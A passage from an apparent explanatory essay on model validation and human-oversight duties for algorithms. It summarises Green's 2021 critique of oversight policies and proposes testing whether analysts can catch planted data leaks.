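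The last cell shows that a validation can comply with a duty to validate and still mislead. A hospital that compared all of Epic's scores with its patients' diagnoses would have met that duty and obtained an AUC of 0.87. Bought models are harder to validate because the vendor may keep the code and data secret. The guidance recognises this but still expects banks to understand how such a model works and to monitor its results.

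### Whether oversight duties do harm

Requiring people to oversee an algorithm is useful only if they can do it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for human oversight and compares them with research on how people use algorithms. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction that an agency can avoid by having someone approve every output. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion or require oversight to be "meaningful". Green found that people tend to follow bad advice and override good advice, and that neither explanations nor training reliably prevents this.

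Green also argues that such duties make matters worse. Once a rule requires a person to catch a system's errors, an agency can adopt that system without defending it on its merits. When the system fails, people blame whoever was operating it. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose to use the system more responsible than the detective.

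The same could happen with a generated model. If the analyst at the lender signs a form confirming that she reviewed the model, managers may feel safe using it, and she will be responsible for a leak that her screen did not show.

The evidence for the first argument is good, but most of it concerns a different task. Green uses "oversight" to mean judgement about a single output, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a defendant's risk score. Approving a model before use happens once, allows more time, and can draw on code and data, so people might do better at it. Results from the experiments with planted errors are discouraging, but participants had very little time. The claim that oversight duties legitimise bad systems rests on examples. Testing it would require finding out whether agencies with such a duty adopt worse algorithms than agencies without one.

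There is also a good case for keeping a person involved. Green argues against simply removing human oversight, and mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Frontline staff sometimes know things that are not in the data, and somebody must have the authority to switch a system off. People may also do better if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice.

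Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that both the algorithm and the planned oversight work, and that the public then review and approve the decision. Only the evidence about oversight is unusual, and a lender could collect some of it with an inexpensive test. Before relying on its analysts to catch leakage, it could give them a few models with known leaks among some sound ones and count how many they find. If they find few, adding another sign-off will not make the next model safer.
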